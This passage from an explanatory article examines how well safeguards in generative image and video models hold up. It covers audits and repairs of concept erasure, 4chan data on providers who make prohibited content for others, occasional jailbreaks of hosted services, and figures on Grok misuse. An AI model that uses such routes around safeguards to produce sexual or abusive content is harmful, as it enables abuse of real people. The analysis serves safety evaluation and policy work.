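Zhu then used the audit to repair the edited models by removing the directions through which the concept had returned. After the repair, NudeNet found no nudity in 1,500 new images from the UCE model, so the true rate is probably below 0.25%. Removing the same number of random directions also lowered the rate from 16.2% to 1.4%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the audit. The audit mattered more for the model in which RECE had erased churches. There, the repair reduced the rate of church images from 7.1% to 2.1%, while removing random directions raised it to 8.8%. Both results are for models with fixed weights, so they don't measure how well the repair would survive further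 training.

### How much a default can deter

Developers can reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. Some people will give up if a downloaded model refuses or never learned to generate what they want, and a company that hosts the model gets a working filter without building one.

Cui and colleagues describe the people who post requests on 4chan as generally lacking the skill to make the content themselves. Hardware is another obstacle, since running Wan2.1 takes about 24 GB of graphics memory, three times as much as a popular image model. A safeguard that takes skill to get around could add to these obstacles.

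But the same data also shows that people get past default safeguards by asking someone with the skill and hardware to make the content for them. The most active of these providers posted 780 items. Suppose 1,000 people want a prohibited video and a default safeguard stops 900 of them from making it. If each of the other 100 also makes videos for four people who were stopped, 500 people still get one, and the safeguard would prevent half of the videos instead of nine tenths.

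Legal penalties can deter private users too. Britain has banned adapting AI models to generate child sexual abuse material and distributing such models, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), which relays a report by The Guardian. Developing a model for hyperrealistic material of this kind is punishable by up to five years in prison. Enforcing the law after the fact is harder than blocking a request, but the law still applies when someone runs a model on a home computer, beyond the reach of a host's filter.

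The case for protecting hosted services is stronger. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with about 590 AI-generated sexual images and videos a day in their 4chan collection. The first figure is an estimate of everything a service generated and the second is a count of explicit files posted on one board, so they aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that weak checks on a single popular service can allow a lot of abuse. On the 4chan board, the researchers saw only a few cases of people using jailbreaks to get such content from general-purpose services that restrict it.

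None of these figures directly measures the effect of a default safeguard. Comparing misuse of Cosmos and Wan wouldn't isolate that effect either, because people who want sexual videos have little reason to choose a generator built for robots and self-driving cars. A better test would release two otherwise similar versions of one model, one with an erased concept or a built-in filter and one without, and count the add-ons and harmful videos people made with each.
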